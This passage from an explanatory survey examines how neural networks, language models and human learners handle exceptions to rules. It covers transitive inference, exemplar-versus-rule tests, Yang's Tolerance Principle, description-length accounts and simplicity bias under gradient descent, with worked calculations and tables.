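The order of training mattered even though the total number of exceptions stayed the same. When the share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50% over the run, 51% of networks ended up following both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 41% when the share stayed at 25% and 29% when it fell. Rubruck and colleagues then gave every network the same final block of mixed trials. The benefit of starting with the rule shrank but remained, while the harm from starting with the exceptions disappeared, so that harm probably came from what the networks had seen last.

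Early success followed by a drop does occur in at least one other setting. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, ten simulated robots learned to follow spoken-style commands, and two of the commands had swapped meanings. Nine of the ten robots carried out the swapped commands fairly well at first, then worse, then better than before. Their final success rates on these commands ranged from 5% to 90%.

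### How one exception bends a ranking

Overregularisation is usually temporary, but an exception can also have a lasting effect on how a network treats items that obey the rule. Cheng and Lippl studied this in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (2025) using transitive inference, a task in which a learner sees that A > B and B > C and has to work out that A > C. They added one training pair that contradicts the order.

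Take five items, with the training pairs A > B, B > C, C > D and D > E, plus the exception D > B. No ranking can satisfy all five, because B, C and D now form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network has a very wide hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training changes only the output weights. For any two items X and Y, its output is

r(X) − r(Y) + t(X, Y).

Here r is the rank the network assigns to each item, and t is a correction it stores for one pair. A positive output means X > Y. Pairs not in training have no stored correction, so their output depends only on the ranks.

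How much the network relies on each part depends on α, the setting that runs from pure ranking at 0 to a pure lookup table at 1. In between, training finds the smallest weights that give an output of 1 for every training pair. Cheng and Lippl's 2026 paper shows that this amounts to minimising

2/(1 − α) × (sum of r²) + 1/α × (sum of t²).

Solving this for α = 0.2 gives the following ranks.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
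|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exception | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.91 |
| With D > B | 0.61 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.61 |

The exception has reversed the order of B, C and D. For D against B, the ranks contribute 0.17 and the stored correction adds 0.83, for a total of 1. For B against C, the ranks now give the wrong order, but a correction of 1.09 outweighs this error. The network gets both training pairs right.

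This reduces the outputs for the new pairs, from 1.27 to 0.52 for A against D and from 1.82 to 1.22 for A against E. Both are still positive, so the answers are still right, but less noise would overturn them. The reversal happens because training discourages large ranks. If B sinks below zero, the network can keep A well above B without giving A a very high rank. D rises above zero for the same reason, since E then doesn't need to be so low.

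In longer lists the distortion can produce wrong answers. With seven items, A to G, and the exception E > C, Cheng and Lippl's simulations gave correct generalisation only for α below 0.3. Solving the equations puts the first failure at about 0.28, where E ranks above B even though training included B > C, C > D and D > E. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons has an α of about 0.15, so it would generalise correctly on this list. Adding ordered items outside the loop makes the task much harder, while lengthening the loop has less effect.

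Weight decay is harmful here, although it helped networks recover modular addition from random mislabelling. It lets the network leave some training pairs unfitted, so the ranking, which the exception has distorted, has more influence on the answers. In the five-item example, strong enough weight decay would leave the exception, D > B, correct but make two of the rule's own examples, B > C and C > D, wrong.

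Cheng and Lippl (2026) tested these predictions by further training Llama and Qwen language models, with one to four billion weights, on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. The models mostly ranked items correctly when both were on the same side of the loop. When the items were on opposite sides, results varied widely, and some models were wrong more than half the time. Increasing the penalty on weight changes made one model systematically wrong about whether the third team would beat the seventh, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes fixed hidden features, so this agreement may not extend to networks that learn their features from scratch.

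### Rules or resemblance?

An exemplar-based learner can get new items right without learning anything like a rule. In such a learner, a stored exception influences everything that resembles it, including items that follow the rule.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test to separate these two kinds of generalization. In its example, an object's name depends on its colour and not its shape. Green objects are *daxes* and purple objects are *feps*. After training, the learner has to name a green circle.

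| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either name | either name |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either name |

Under partial exposure, the two purple objects show that shape makes no difference, so a learner that favours the simplest rule relies on colour. An exemplar-based learner has evidence for both labels, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. A drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure is therefore a sign of exemplar-based generalisation. The cue conflict condition shows which feature the learner detects more easily.

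Dasgupta and colleagues applied the test to film reviews, with sentiment in place of colour and the word "film" in place of shape. A small text network scored 84% in the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained "film". It scored 30% under partial exposure, where the word appeared only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. "Film" was much easier for the network to detect than sentiment, which accounts for some of the drop. But image networks trained on celebrity faces also did worse under partial exposure, even when the two features were equally easy to detect. In one case, leaving all the blond women out of the training data raised accuracy on blond men from about 60% to 75%.

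In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues had the language model GPT-J turn invented adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model to GPT-J's public training text and compared their predictions with GPT-J's output. The two models matched GPT-J equally well on adjective endings that nearly always take the same suffix, such as *-ish* in *friquish*. On endings that vary, the exemplar-based model did slightly better. It matched GPT-J 70.3% of the time on *-ous* adjectives, against 65.7% for the best rule-based model. On *-ive* adjectives it matched 68.8% of the time against 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

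Hofmann and colleagues drew a stronger argument from word frequency. GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even for adjective endings that almost always take *-ness*, such as *-ish*. A rule that applies to every adjective in *-ish* would not produce this difference, so GPT-J must have stored information about individual words and can't have relied on rules alone. It may still have learned a rule and also memorised common words that follow it.

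Behaviour that looks rule-based can also be misleading. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) showed in simulations with invented verb distributions that models which store only exemplars can appear to learn an abstract pattern first. Testing whether a network has learned a rule may therefore require examining its weights, as researchers have done for modular addition.

### Exceptions in a language model's training text

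Language models read many general statements and many exceptions to them. Airplanes are fast, for example, but a particular airplane may not be. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, trained a language model with 68 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories, adding stories about two invented categories: *pezzdens*, which are fast, and *valins*, which are poor. In one version, every added story described an exception, stating at least twice that a certain valin was not poor or a certain pezzden was not fast, without giving a reason or mentioning the general rule. Other versions repeated the rule, described individuals that followed it, or gave contexts that made it more or less likely to hold. Another mixed all of these kinds of story.

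Mun and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the word "fast" after different openings. It should be highest for pezzdens with new engines, lower for plain pezzdens, about the same or slightly lower for blue ones, lower still for those with old engines, and lowest for slow pezzdens. Each model's score is the share of neighbouring pairs in this list that it put in the right order. The mixture scored highest, at 0.51, and the exception-only version lowest, at about 0.41.

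The largest effect was on the comparison between plain and blue pezzdens, and the matching one for valins. The model trained on plain repetition passed these comparisons 90% of the time, the model trained on the mixture 62%, and the model trained only on exceptions 17%. The exception-only model had never read that pezzdens are fast, so it had no default association to lose, although Mun and colleagues conclude that exception-only text "largely erases the default association". Its score shows what happens when the counterexample share is 100%.

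The mixture is closer to ordinary text, and it produced the best overall score with the exceptions included. No version contained the same mixture without exceptions, so the exceptions may have helped, hurt or made no difference. The reported uncertainty also measures variation across points in training, not across seeds.

Results from existing models are inconclusive. Mun and colleagues searched the training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 3, for exceptions to 199 common associations. One such exception was a hunter's mention of a small moose. In Pythia, associations with more exceptions tended to score slightly lower, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.18. In OLMo 3, the correlations were close to zero. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

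### When do exceptions weaken the rule?

Exceptions have little effect on other items when the network can detect what distinguishes them from items that follow the rule. On the sine curve, position distinguishes the shifted stretch, so the network can fit it with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. In the ranking task, the exception D > B shares D with the new pair A > D and B with the new pair B > E, so changing the rank of either item to fit the exception also affects a new pair. A network with a larger α stores the exception more easily, but its ranking is distorted more.

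When exceptions are hard to tell apart from regular items, networks usually apply the rule to them too. For *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2021), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained thousands of image networks on random portions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on pictures left out of training. Training on more data improved accuracy on typical pictures but reduced it on some ambiguous ones, in some cases to below chance. The mix of typical and unusual pictures was the same on average in every portion, so a larger training set can make networks more likely to misapply a rule to its exceptions even when the exceptions' share of the data does not change.

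Exceptions can in turn affect how a network handles regular cases if they are common enough. About 7% of Spanish verbs change their stem in the *yo* form and throughout the present subjunctive. For example, *salir*, "to leave", has *salgo* and *salga* but *sales*. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer on sets of verbs in which 10%, 50% or 90% were irregular in this way. When 90% were irregular, the transformers got 88–90% of forms right for new irregular verbs but only 24–29% for new regular ones, even though the regular pattern is simpler.

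The share of irregular verbs in training had a much smaller effect on how transformers handled invented verbs. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues (2025) gave similar transformers two forms of a made-up verb with different stems, such as *llutes* and *lluso*, and asked for a third. When 10% or 50% of the training verbs were irregular, the transformers chose the regular and irregular stems about equally often. At 90%, they chose the irregular stem about 57% of the time. Spanish speakers chose the regular stem about two-thirds of the time. So even with 10% irregular verbs in training, the transformers extended the irregular pattern to new words more readily than people do.

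The Spanish experiments tested only three shares of exceptions, which is too few to locate a point where the networks' behavior switches. They therefore can't show whether such a point matches the Tolerance Principle, a formula from linguistics for how many exceptions a rule can have and still be applied to new words.

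## Is there a fixed number of exceptions at which a rule should be given up?

No single number works for every rule, but two theories offer a way to calculate a number for each rule. Both compare a rule plus a list of its exceptions with the alternative. The first compares how many bits each takes to store, and the second, the Tolerance Principle, compares how much time each requires for searching memory. Braginsky's *Evaluating models of productivity in language acquisition* draws a similar contrast between two models of how children decide when to generalise, one based partly on how much storage whole words take and the other on search time.

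### The cost in bits

The description length of a set of labels is the number of bits needed to write them down. A learner can write down a rule and then list the items that break it. If there are only two possible labels, knowing which items are exceptions is enough to work out their labels. There are C(N, e) ways to choose e exceptions from N items, so the list costs log₂ C(N, e) bits. For large N this is close to N × H(ε), where

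H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

A learner that minimises description length keeps the approximate rule as long as the list of exceptions takes fewer bits than the exact rule would add. Suppose the exact rule takes 500 bits more than the approximate one. The table leaves out the few bits needed to state the number of exceptions.

| Training items | Cost of listing 1% of them | Cost of listing 100 of them | Most exceptions worth listing | As a share |
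|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 bits | 464 bits | 111 | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 803 bits | 803 bits | 56 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 8,073 bits | 1,136 bits | 39 | 0.039% |

If exceptions stay at 1% of the data, the list of them takes about ten times as many bits each time the dataset grows tenfold, while the exact rule takes the same number as before. If the number of exceptions stays at 100, the list grows only because it takes more bits to pick out one item from a larger set. The switch point depends on both the number and the share of exceptions, but mostly on the number. When the dataset grows a hundredfold, the tolerated number falls by about two thirds and the tolerated share falls by a factor of almost 300.

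Exceptions that follow a pattern take fewer bits to describe, because the learner can describe the pattern once instead of listing each exception. If a 60-bit condition picks out all the exceptions among 1,000 items, it is shorter than a list once there are eight or more exceptions.

The result is very different when no exact rule exists, as with random mislabelling. The alternative is to list every label, which takes N bits for N examples with two equally common labels. A rule that takes 100 bits to write down is worth keeping up to about 32% exceptions in a set of 1,000 and about 44% in a set of 10,000. As the set grows, the limit approaches 50%, the majority-label limit for two classes. More data therefore makes this kind of learner more tolerant of exceptions, unless a better rule is available, in which case it makes the learner less tolerant.

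This is hard to apply to neural networks mainly because the length of a rule depends on the code used to write it. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) uses the networks themselves as the code. A network trained on the examples so far predicts the next output, and the length of that output is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The network is then retrained with that example included, and the process repeats. Outputs that a network predicts with high probability add little length, so the same data can have different lengths for different networks.

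In one task, each input symbol had a matching output symbol, which appeared three times if the word *thrice* came before the input. The networks were trained on every symbol alone but on only some of them after *thrice*. "Output the matching symbol once" was therefore an approximate rule, and the *thrice* examples were its counterexamples. With 6 counterexamples, every type of network had a shorter code for new *thrice* inputs when the output appeared once than when it appeared three times, as the exact rule required. The exact rule gave the shorter code at 24 counterexamples for a convolutional network and at 36 for a recurrent network with attention. For a transformer, the approximate rule still gave the shorter code at 36. The training procedure did not reward short codes, so these differences came from the networks' designs and the way they learned.

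### The cost in search time

The linguist Charles Yang developed the Tolerance Principle to explain when children extend a pattern to new words, and set it out at length in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016). Linguists call such a pattern productive. According to the principle, a rule that could apply to N words is productive if and only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N/ln N,

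where ln is the natural logarithm. The derivation in Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* rests on five assumptions:

1. A speaker looks for a stored word form by going through a list one item at a time, so the item in position i takes i steps.
2. The list runs from the most frequent word to the least frequent, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law. The second word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on.
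3. If there is a rule, the speaker checks the whole list of exceptions before applying it. Applying the rule takes no further time.
4. The exceptions also follow Zipf's law among themselves, and they make up the same share of the words people use as of the vocabulary, e/N.
5. The learner chooses whichever system is faster on average.

Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all N words. Let H_N be the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The word in position i has probability 1/(i × H_N) and takes i steps to reach, so it adds 1/H_N to the average. There are N words, and the average search therefore takes

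N/H_N steps.

With a rule, a speaker who needs an exception searches a list of only e words, which takes e/H_e steps on average. For a regular word, the speaker goes through all e exceptions first. The average is

(e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e.

If exceptions are a small part of the vocabulary, the second term gets nearly all the weight and the average is close to e. The rule is then faster when e is less than about N/H_N. Replacing H_N with ln N, which grows at nearly the same rate, gives Yang's formula. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) distinguishes this version, which holds for large N, from the principle's base form, which compares the two search times directly.

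| Words (N) | N/ln N | Tolerated share | Most exceptions under N/ln N | Most exceptions under the base form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.77 | 36.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 21.7% | 21 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 14.5% | 144 | 152 |
| 10,000 | 1,085.7 | 10.9% | 1,085 | 1,133 |

The number of exceptions a rule can tolerate rises with N, but the tolerated share falls because it equals 1/ln N. Yang concludes that rules are easier to learn from a small vocabulary, as long as it contains enough regular words.

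Description length gives the opposite result when the alternative is also to list everything, since a larger dataset then raises the share of exceptions that a rule can have. The theories differ because, once the learner has stored a rule, another regular word adds few bits to the description, whereas in Yang's model every use of a regular word requires another search through all the exceptions.

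The assumption of a one-by-one search has drawn criticism, because the brain processes many things in parallel. Yang replies that a parallel brain can still work through a list in order, as when someone recites the digits of pi. He also cites data on almost 40,000 words, in which a word's frequency rank was a better predictor of how quickly people recognised it than its raw frequency. This supports an effect of rank, but other mechanisms could also produce one.

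### How the approximation changes the verdict

The approximation N/ln N matters most for small vocabularies, which are the ones researchers use in experiments. With 16 words and six exceptions, the exact harmonic sums give an average of 4.67 steps with the rule and 4.73 without it. The rule is slightly faster, so the exact calculation allows a sixth exception, but N/ln N gives a limit of 5.77, which allows only five.

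Yang acknowledges that the approximation is poor for small N. His 2018 version of the guide lists thresholds calculated from both N/H_N and N/ln N. For nine words, N/H_N gives three exceptions and N/ln N gives four, the number children appeared to tolerate in an experiment. He calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective".

But N/H_N is also an approximation. It has the correct harmonic sum, but it treats the average time with a rule as e, even though speakers find most exceptions before the end of the list. For nine words, the full search time is 3.08 steps with a rule and four exceptions, 3.44 with a rule and five exceptions, and 3.18 without a rule. The base form therefore allows four exceptions, the same as N/ln N, and the puzzle disappears in this case. The puzzle remains for 16 words, where N/H_N allows four exceptions, N/ln N allows five and the base form allows six.

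Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, solved the base form numerically and found thresholds of 23.24 for 100 words and 152.77 for 1,000, both above Yang's. They also objected to the fourth assumption, since the number of exceptions doesn't determine how common they are. In one example with three regular words and seven exceptions, they calculated that a rule saves time if the regular words are second, fifth and sixth in frequency, but not if they are the three rarest.

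The objection is sound, but the example has the effect backwards. Ma and colleagues multiply each exception's probability by the exceptions' share of the vocabulary, which counts their number twice and makes the weights add up to less than one. If each word is weighted by its frequency, the rule takes 3.78 steps in the first case and 3.20 in the second, compared with 3.42 for a full list. A rule is therefore more likely to be faster than a full list when its exceptions are common words, because speakers then search through them for a regular word less often. English irregular verbs tend to be common, so the standard formula may set the limit on exceptions to *-ed* too low.

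Ma and colleagues also tested the principle on recordings of eight children. They counted the verbs each child had used up to the first overregularised form, such as *holded*, a sign that the child has learned the *-ed* rule. Seven of the eight had used more irregular verbs than N/ln N allows. Adam, for example, had used 306 verbs, 62 of them irregular, and his limit was 53.5. Only Peter, with 67 irregular verbs out of 424, was below his limit of 70.1. However, recordings capture only part of a child's vocabulary and are more likely to miss rare verbs, most of which are regular. Yang had attributed similar discrepancies for two of these children to sampling error.

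### Which words belong in the count?

The Tolerance Principle gives a definite number only after someone has decided which words the rule could apply to. For the English past tense, *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (Schuler, Yang and Newport, 2016) reports Yang's count of 1,022 verbs in speech to children. Of these, 127 are irregular, which is below the limit of 147 exceptions, so *-ed* is productive. Eight of the verbs end in *-ing* in their basic form, but only *sing*, *ring* and *spring* change to *-ang*. The other five exceed the limit of 3.8 exceptions for eight words, so this pattern is not productive.

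A child's count of exceptions changes as the child learns new words. A child who knows only *sing*, *ring* and *bring* has two verbs that follow the *-ang* pattern and one exception, which is below the limit of 2.7 for three verbs. *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (Yang, 2023) uses this to explain why a few children say *brang*. As they learn *swing*, *fling* and other verbs, the pattern gains too many exceptions, and they should stop extending it.

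If no rule is productive for the whole vocabulary, Yang's learner divides the words into groups and looks for a rule within each. Suppose 20 of 50 words follow one pattern, 20 follow a second and 10 follow a third. The limit for 50 words is 12.8 exceptions, and each pattern has at least 30, so none is productive. But if some feature, such as gender or a word's final sound, identifies the first two groups, each can have its own rule. The third pattern then covers all 10 remaining words and becomes productive for them.

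Yang argues that German plurals work this way. The ending *-s* covers only about 3% of the nouns that young children commonly hear, yet German speakers use it for new words such as *iPhone*. Once rules based on gender and sound cover most of the other nouns, few remain as exceptions to *-s*. Dividing the words this way lets the principle account for rules that apply to a small minority of words. It also makes the principle harder to test on natural languages, because a researcher who divides the words differently can reach a different conclusion. Yang answers that there must be independent evidence that children know the relevant features before they learn the rule.

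### Nine nouns and sixteen sentences

Experiments with invented languages avoid this problem, since the researcher chooses all the words. Schuler and colleagues taught nine nonsense nouns to 15 children, aged five to eight, and 20 adults. Regular nouns formed the plural with *ka*, and each exception had its own ending. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions. One version of the language had five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the other had three regular nouns and six exceptions. Participants heard 72 sentences and then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

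| | Five regular, four exceptions | Three regular, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plural sentences with *ka* | 75% | 58.3% |
| New plurals with *ka*, children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| New plurals with *ka*, adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |

Six of the seven children in the first group used *ka* every time, compared with one of the eight in the second. The other children in the second group most often left the noun unchanged. *Ka* was the most common ending in both versions, so a preference for the most common ending does not explain the difference on its own.

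Unlike the children, adults used *ka* at a rate not significantly different from the percentage of plural sentences that contained it, as probability matching predicts. Researchers call the children's behaviour regularising, which means applying a pattern more consistently than they heard it. The distinction is less clear than these labels suggest, because the adults' two averages were not significantly different from each other either, and such averages can hide a split between individuals.

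The experiment is only weak evidence for the exact formula. Regular nouns were a majority in the first version and a minority in the second, so a learner that required a simple majority of nouns to be regular would behave the same way as one that used N/ln N. The groups were also small, and no child learned a language with five exceptions.

Shi and Emond separated the two explanations in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* (2023). They played 16 Russian examples to each of 48 infants, aged 14 months, who were not learning Russian. A regular example was a three-word sentence followed by the same sentence with two words swapped, which were the first two for half the infants and the last two for the other half. An exception was a sentence with no reordered version. One group heard 11 regular examples and 5 exceptions, and the other heard 10 and 6. Regular examples were a clear majority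 in both groups, but only the first group had fewer exceptions than the limit of 5.77.

Shi and Emond then played new sentences that followed either the infants' own rule or the other group's rule, and measured how long the infants looked at a screen. Infants who had heard five exceptions looked 2.3 seconds longer per trial when the sentences followed the other group's rule (p = 0.005). With six exceptions the difference was only 0.54 seconds, which was not significant (p = 0.17).

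This is the most precise test of the formula in humans, but the result is not strong. The comparison between the two groups gave p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test and a Bayes factor of about 2, meaning the data were only twice as likely if the groups differed in the predicted direction as if they did not. Shi and Emond also combined these infants with those from their earlier experiments, for a total of 96. A sudden step at the predicted point fit the looking times better than a straight line did, but it explained only 6.8% of the variation, against 3.2% for the line.

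If the infants did switch between five and six exceptions, their behaviour matched N/ln N better than it matched the search-time model from which Yang derived that formula, because the base form of the model allows six. The same problem arises in an earlier experiment that Shi and Emond describe, in which one-year-olds failed to generalise with 8 exceptions out of 24. That is above the N/ln N limit of 7.55, but the base form allows it by a margin of 0.04 steps.

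The infants' examples were also equally frequent, contrary to Zipf's law. With equal frequencies, the average search takes 8.5 steps for a list of 16 items and 5.1 steps for a rule with six exceptions. The rule would be faster for any number of exceptions below 16, so a learner would never give it up to save search time. Yang notes the mismatch and writes that "an idealized model of the reality does better than reality itself". He has also acknowledged that the formula may be a lucky guess. Another possibility is that children need some large majority of regular examples, and that N/ln N happens to give about the right cutoff for small sets.

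### Does repetition count?

Linguists distinguish types, which are different words, from tokens, which are individual uses of them. If a child hears *walked* 50 times and *jumped* twice, that is two types and 52 tokens. The Tolerance Principle counts only types, and repetition matters only because a child has to hear a word often enough to learn it. In *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, Kapatsinski (2023) argues that both type and token frequency are needed to explain what speakers learn. Token frequency measures experience with a particular unit, while type frequency measures the variety of contexts in which it occurs.

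Recent evidence suggests that repetition has its own effect. Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, in which people learned plural endings in an invented language. Participants learned an ending faster, and extended it to new nouns more often, when it appeared on more nouns (higher type frequency) or more often on the same number of nouns (higher token frequency). Two computational models that learn from one example at a time correctly predicted the general pattern. Elsner and Smith go further, using a human experiment and neural network simulations to suggest that type frequency may only be a proxy for token frequency.

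The participants in the 2025 experiments were adults, and Schuler and colleagues also found that adults followed token frequency. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a theory that all learners count only types, but they don't show whether young children ignore repetition. The distinction between types and tokens is less natural for neural networks, because every example changes the weights each time it appears in training, including repeats.

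### A small language model at the threshold

*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small transformer that other researchers had designed to learn from about as much text as a young child hears. It trains by filling in hidden words from the rest of the sentence. Friedman and colleagues trained copies from scratch on datasets that varied in size and in share of exceptions. For each dataset, they trained one set of networks for 4 epochs and another for 10.

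The first experiment used a word-order rule like the one the infants heard. Each sentence had three made-up words followed by the same words in another order. Regular sentences had the form ABC-BAC and exceptions the form ABC-ACB. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 pairs of sentences made from new words. One sentence in each pair followed the rule and the other had the order ABC-CAB, which never appeared in training. The network passed if it gave the regular sentence a higher overall probability.

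After 4 epochs, networks trained on 4,000 sentences or fewer had learned nothing, even without exceptions. After 10 epochs, networks trained on 1,000 sentences still failed, but those trained on 2,000 had learned something. Networks scored about the same after 10 epochs on 4,000 sentences as after 4 epochs on 10,000. Both processed 40,000 sentences, so repeated sentences seem to have been about as useful as new ones.

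The predicted limit of N/ln N exceptions was a poor guide to which networks would succeed, since many scored high with more exceptions than that. Friedman and colleagues also looked for a sudden drop in scores at the limit. For each of six combinations of dataset size and training time, they fitted one line to the scores of networks with fewer exceptions than the limit and another to the scores of those with more, then tested for a gap between the lines. None of the six gaps was significant.

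The second experiment used a simpler rule. Networks were trained on strings of 16 binary digits. Regular strings began with 1, exceptions began with 0, and the other 15 digits were random. In the test, the network had to prefer a string beginning with 1 to an otherwise identical string beginning with 0. Networks did better than chance when trained on at least about 400 strings for 4 epochs, or at least about 200 for 10 epochs. Accuracy again did not drop significantly at the limit. Where the networks had learned the rule, it fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose.

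The word-order test has a serious weakness, because the alternative in each pair was an order the network had never seen. A network that learned that half of all sentences end in BAC and half in ACB would still assign BAC a higher probability than CAB every time and score 100%. The test therefore measures whether the network has learned the regular order at all, but not whether it would use that order instead of the exceptional one, which is what the Tolerance Principle is about.

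The binary test compares the rule with its exceptions, but it only records which of two options the network gives the higher probability. If 16% of the strings were exceptions, a network that matched probabilities would give 1 a probability of 84%, so it would choose 1 in every pair. Its score would stay at 100% until exceptions made up half the data. The gradual decline therefore doesn't show that the networks matched probabilities. More likely, their choices varied from string to string or run to run, and became less reliable as exceptions grew more common.

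Each score in the second experiment is also an average over three networks that differed only in their starting weights. If each network switched suddenly but at a different share of exceptions, the average could still fall gradually. The first experiment had only one network for each combination of dataset and training time, so random differences between networks could have hidden a small step. With so few runs, a gap could also be real without being statistically significant. All the networks had the same design, so other designs might behave differently.

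Even so, the experiments are good evidence that learning does not fail completely above N/ln N exceptions, at least for this network. The effect of extra epochs is also weaker evidence against the principle than it first appears, because Yang's theory applies to words a child has already learned, and networks that failed without any exceptions had not yet learned enough for the theory to apply.

Networks trained with random mislabelling have exceeded the N/ln N limit by much more. For Doshi and colleagues' modular addition task, the limit is about 12% exceptions, but their networks learned the rule when 35% of the answers were random. For MNIST the limit is 9%, but early in training Baygorrea and Gomes's networks classified most new digits correctly even when 80% of the labels were wrong.

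There is no obvious reason for these networks to follow the Tolerance Principle, because they do not search through a list of exceptions before applying a rule. A standard network performs the same number of calculations for every input of a given size, so extra exceptions do not slow down its answers to regular items. Description length explains these two results better, because with large datasets and no exact rule, keeping the approximate rule gives the shorter description almost up to the majority-label limit. When an exact rule exists, the calculation shows when that rule would be the shorter description, but not whether training will find it.

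## Why can an easy rule survive when the data contradict it?

Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the current loss, rather than comparing whole rules and choosing the one that fits best. Early in training, using a feature that is easy to detect often reduces the loss more, even if another feature fits more examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple functions first. Once the network predicts most examples correctly from the easy feature, little loss remains to make it learn anything else.

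### A model with two features

A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The easy feature equals a × y in a share 1 − ε of the examples and −a × y in the rest, which are the counterexamples. The exact feature always equals b × y, but b is smaller than a. The model's output is

w₁ × easy feature + w₂ × exact feature,

and its sign is the predicted label. The margin is y times the output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Under the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), each example pushes each weight by y times the feature, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

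Both weights start at zero, so that probability is ½ for every example. If the learning rate is η and each update uses the whole training set, the first update gives

w₁ = ½ηa(1 − 2ε) and w₂ = ½ηb.

The margin on a counterexample is then bw₂ − aw₁ = ½η[b² − a²(1 − 2ε)]. It is negative, and the model gets every counterexample wrong, as long as

ε < (1 − b²/a²)/2.

For a = 2 and b = 1, the limit is 37.5%. A feature's size affects the output in two ways, because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and also contributes more for a given weight.

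With more training, the model becomes confident about the regular examples, and their pushes weaken. The counterexamples still push hard, lowering w₁ and raising w₂. The pushes on w₁ eventually balance when aw₁ is about ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.10 at 10% counterexamples. Every example raises w₂, so it keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the easy feature's share of the output shrinks towards zero for any ε above zero. If ε is zero, the easy feature keeps supplying 80% of the output.

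Solving the equations numerically for a = 2, b = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 shows how long the change takes.

| Counterexample share | Updates until the model gets counterexamples right |
|---|---|
| Above 37.5% | 1 |
| 10% | about 90 |
| 1% | about 1,400 |

The switch point is therefore 37.5% after one update, about 10% after 90 updates and about 1% after 1,400. With 10% counterexamples, the easy feature's contribution takes about a million updates to fall to a tenth of the exact feature's.

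This slow approach is typical. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that when a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent with logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, but only at a logarithmic rate. The max-margin solution keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the two-feature model, it ignores the easy feature, since any weight on that feature would bring either the regular examples or the counterexamples closer to the boundary. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur analysed the same kind of model and proved that the easy feature's relative contribution shrinks more slowly when counterexamples are rarer.

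Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with an added visual cue that agreed with the label and one with the cue reversed, so the cue didn't predict the label. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates didn't change the max-margin solution, because they added no new points to separate. Yet networks trained on the larger set relied more on the cue, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both sets contained the same counterexamples, so the counterexamples' share of the data mattered even when their number didn't change.

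### The head start in larger networks

The early threshold also appears in theories of wider networks. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied a two-layer network trained with squared loss. Their proof uses the network's initial similarity to a linear model of its inputs. While it behaves almost linearly, an easy feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared size times its correlation with the label. With balanced classes, that correlation is proportional to 1 − 2ε, as in the two-feature model. When they trained a small image network to recognise coloured digits, colour almost completely determined the network's output up to the second epoch.

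Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that a very wide network at first gives counterexamples the wrong label, on average over its starting weights, if

strength of easy feature × (1 − 2ε) > strength of exact feature.

If strength means squared size, this is the same threshold as before. The theorem covers only an initial period of training, so a network that fails on counterexamples then may still learn them later.

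Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, measured how long the delay lasts in a toy task. Each input contained one symbol from a set of 50 to 500, and the symbol always determined the label. It also contained a two-valued cue that contradicted the label at a rate ν, the counterexample share. Networks tended to stay at an accuracy of 1 − ν, the score from following the cue alone, for many updates before reaching 100%. The table gives the average number of updates over 25 seeds.

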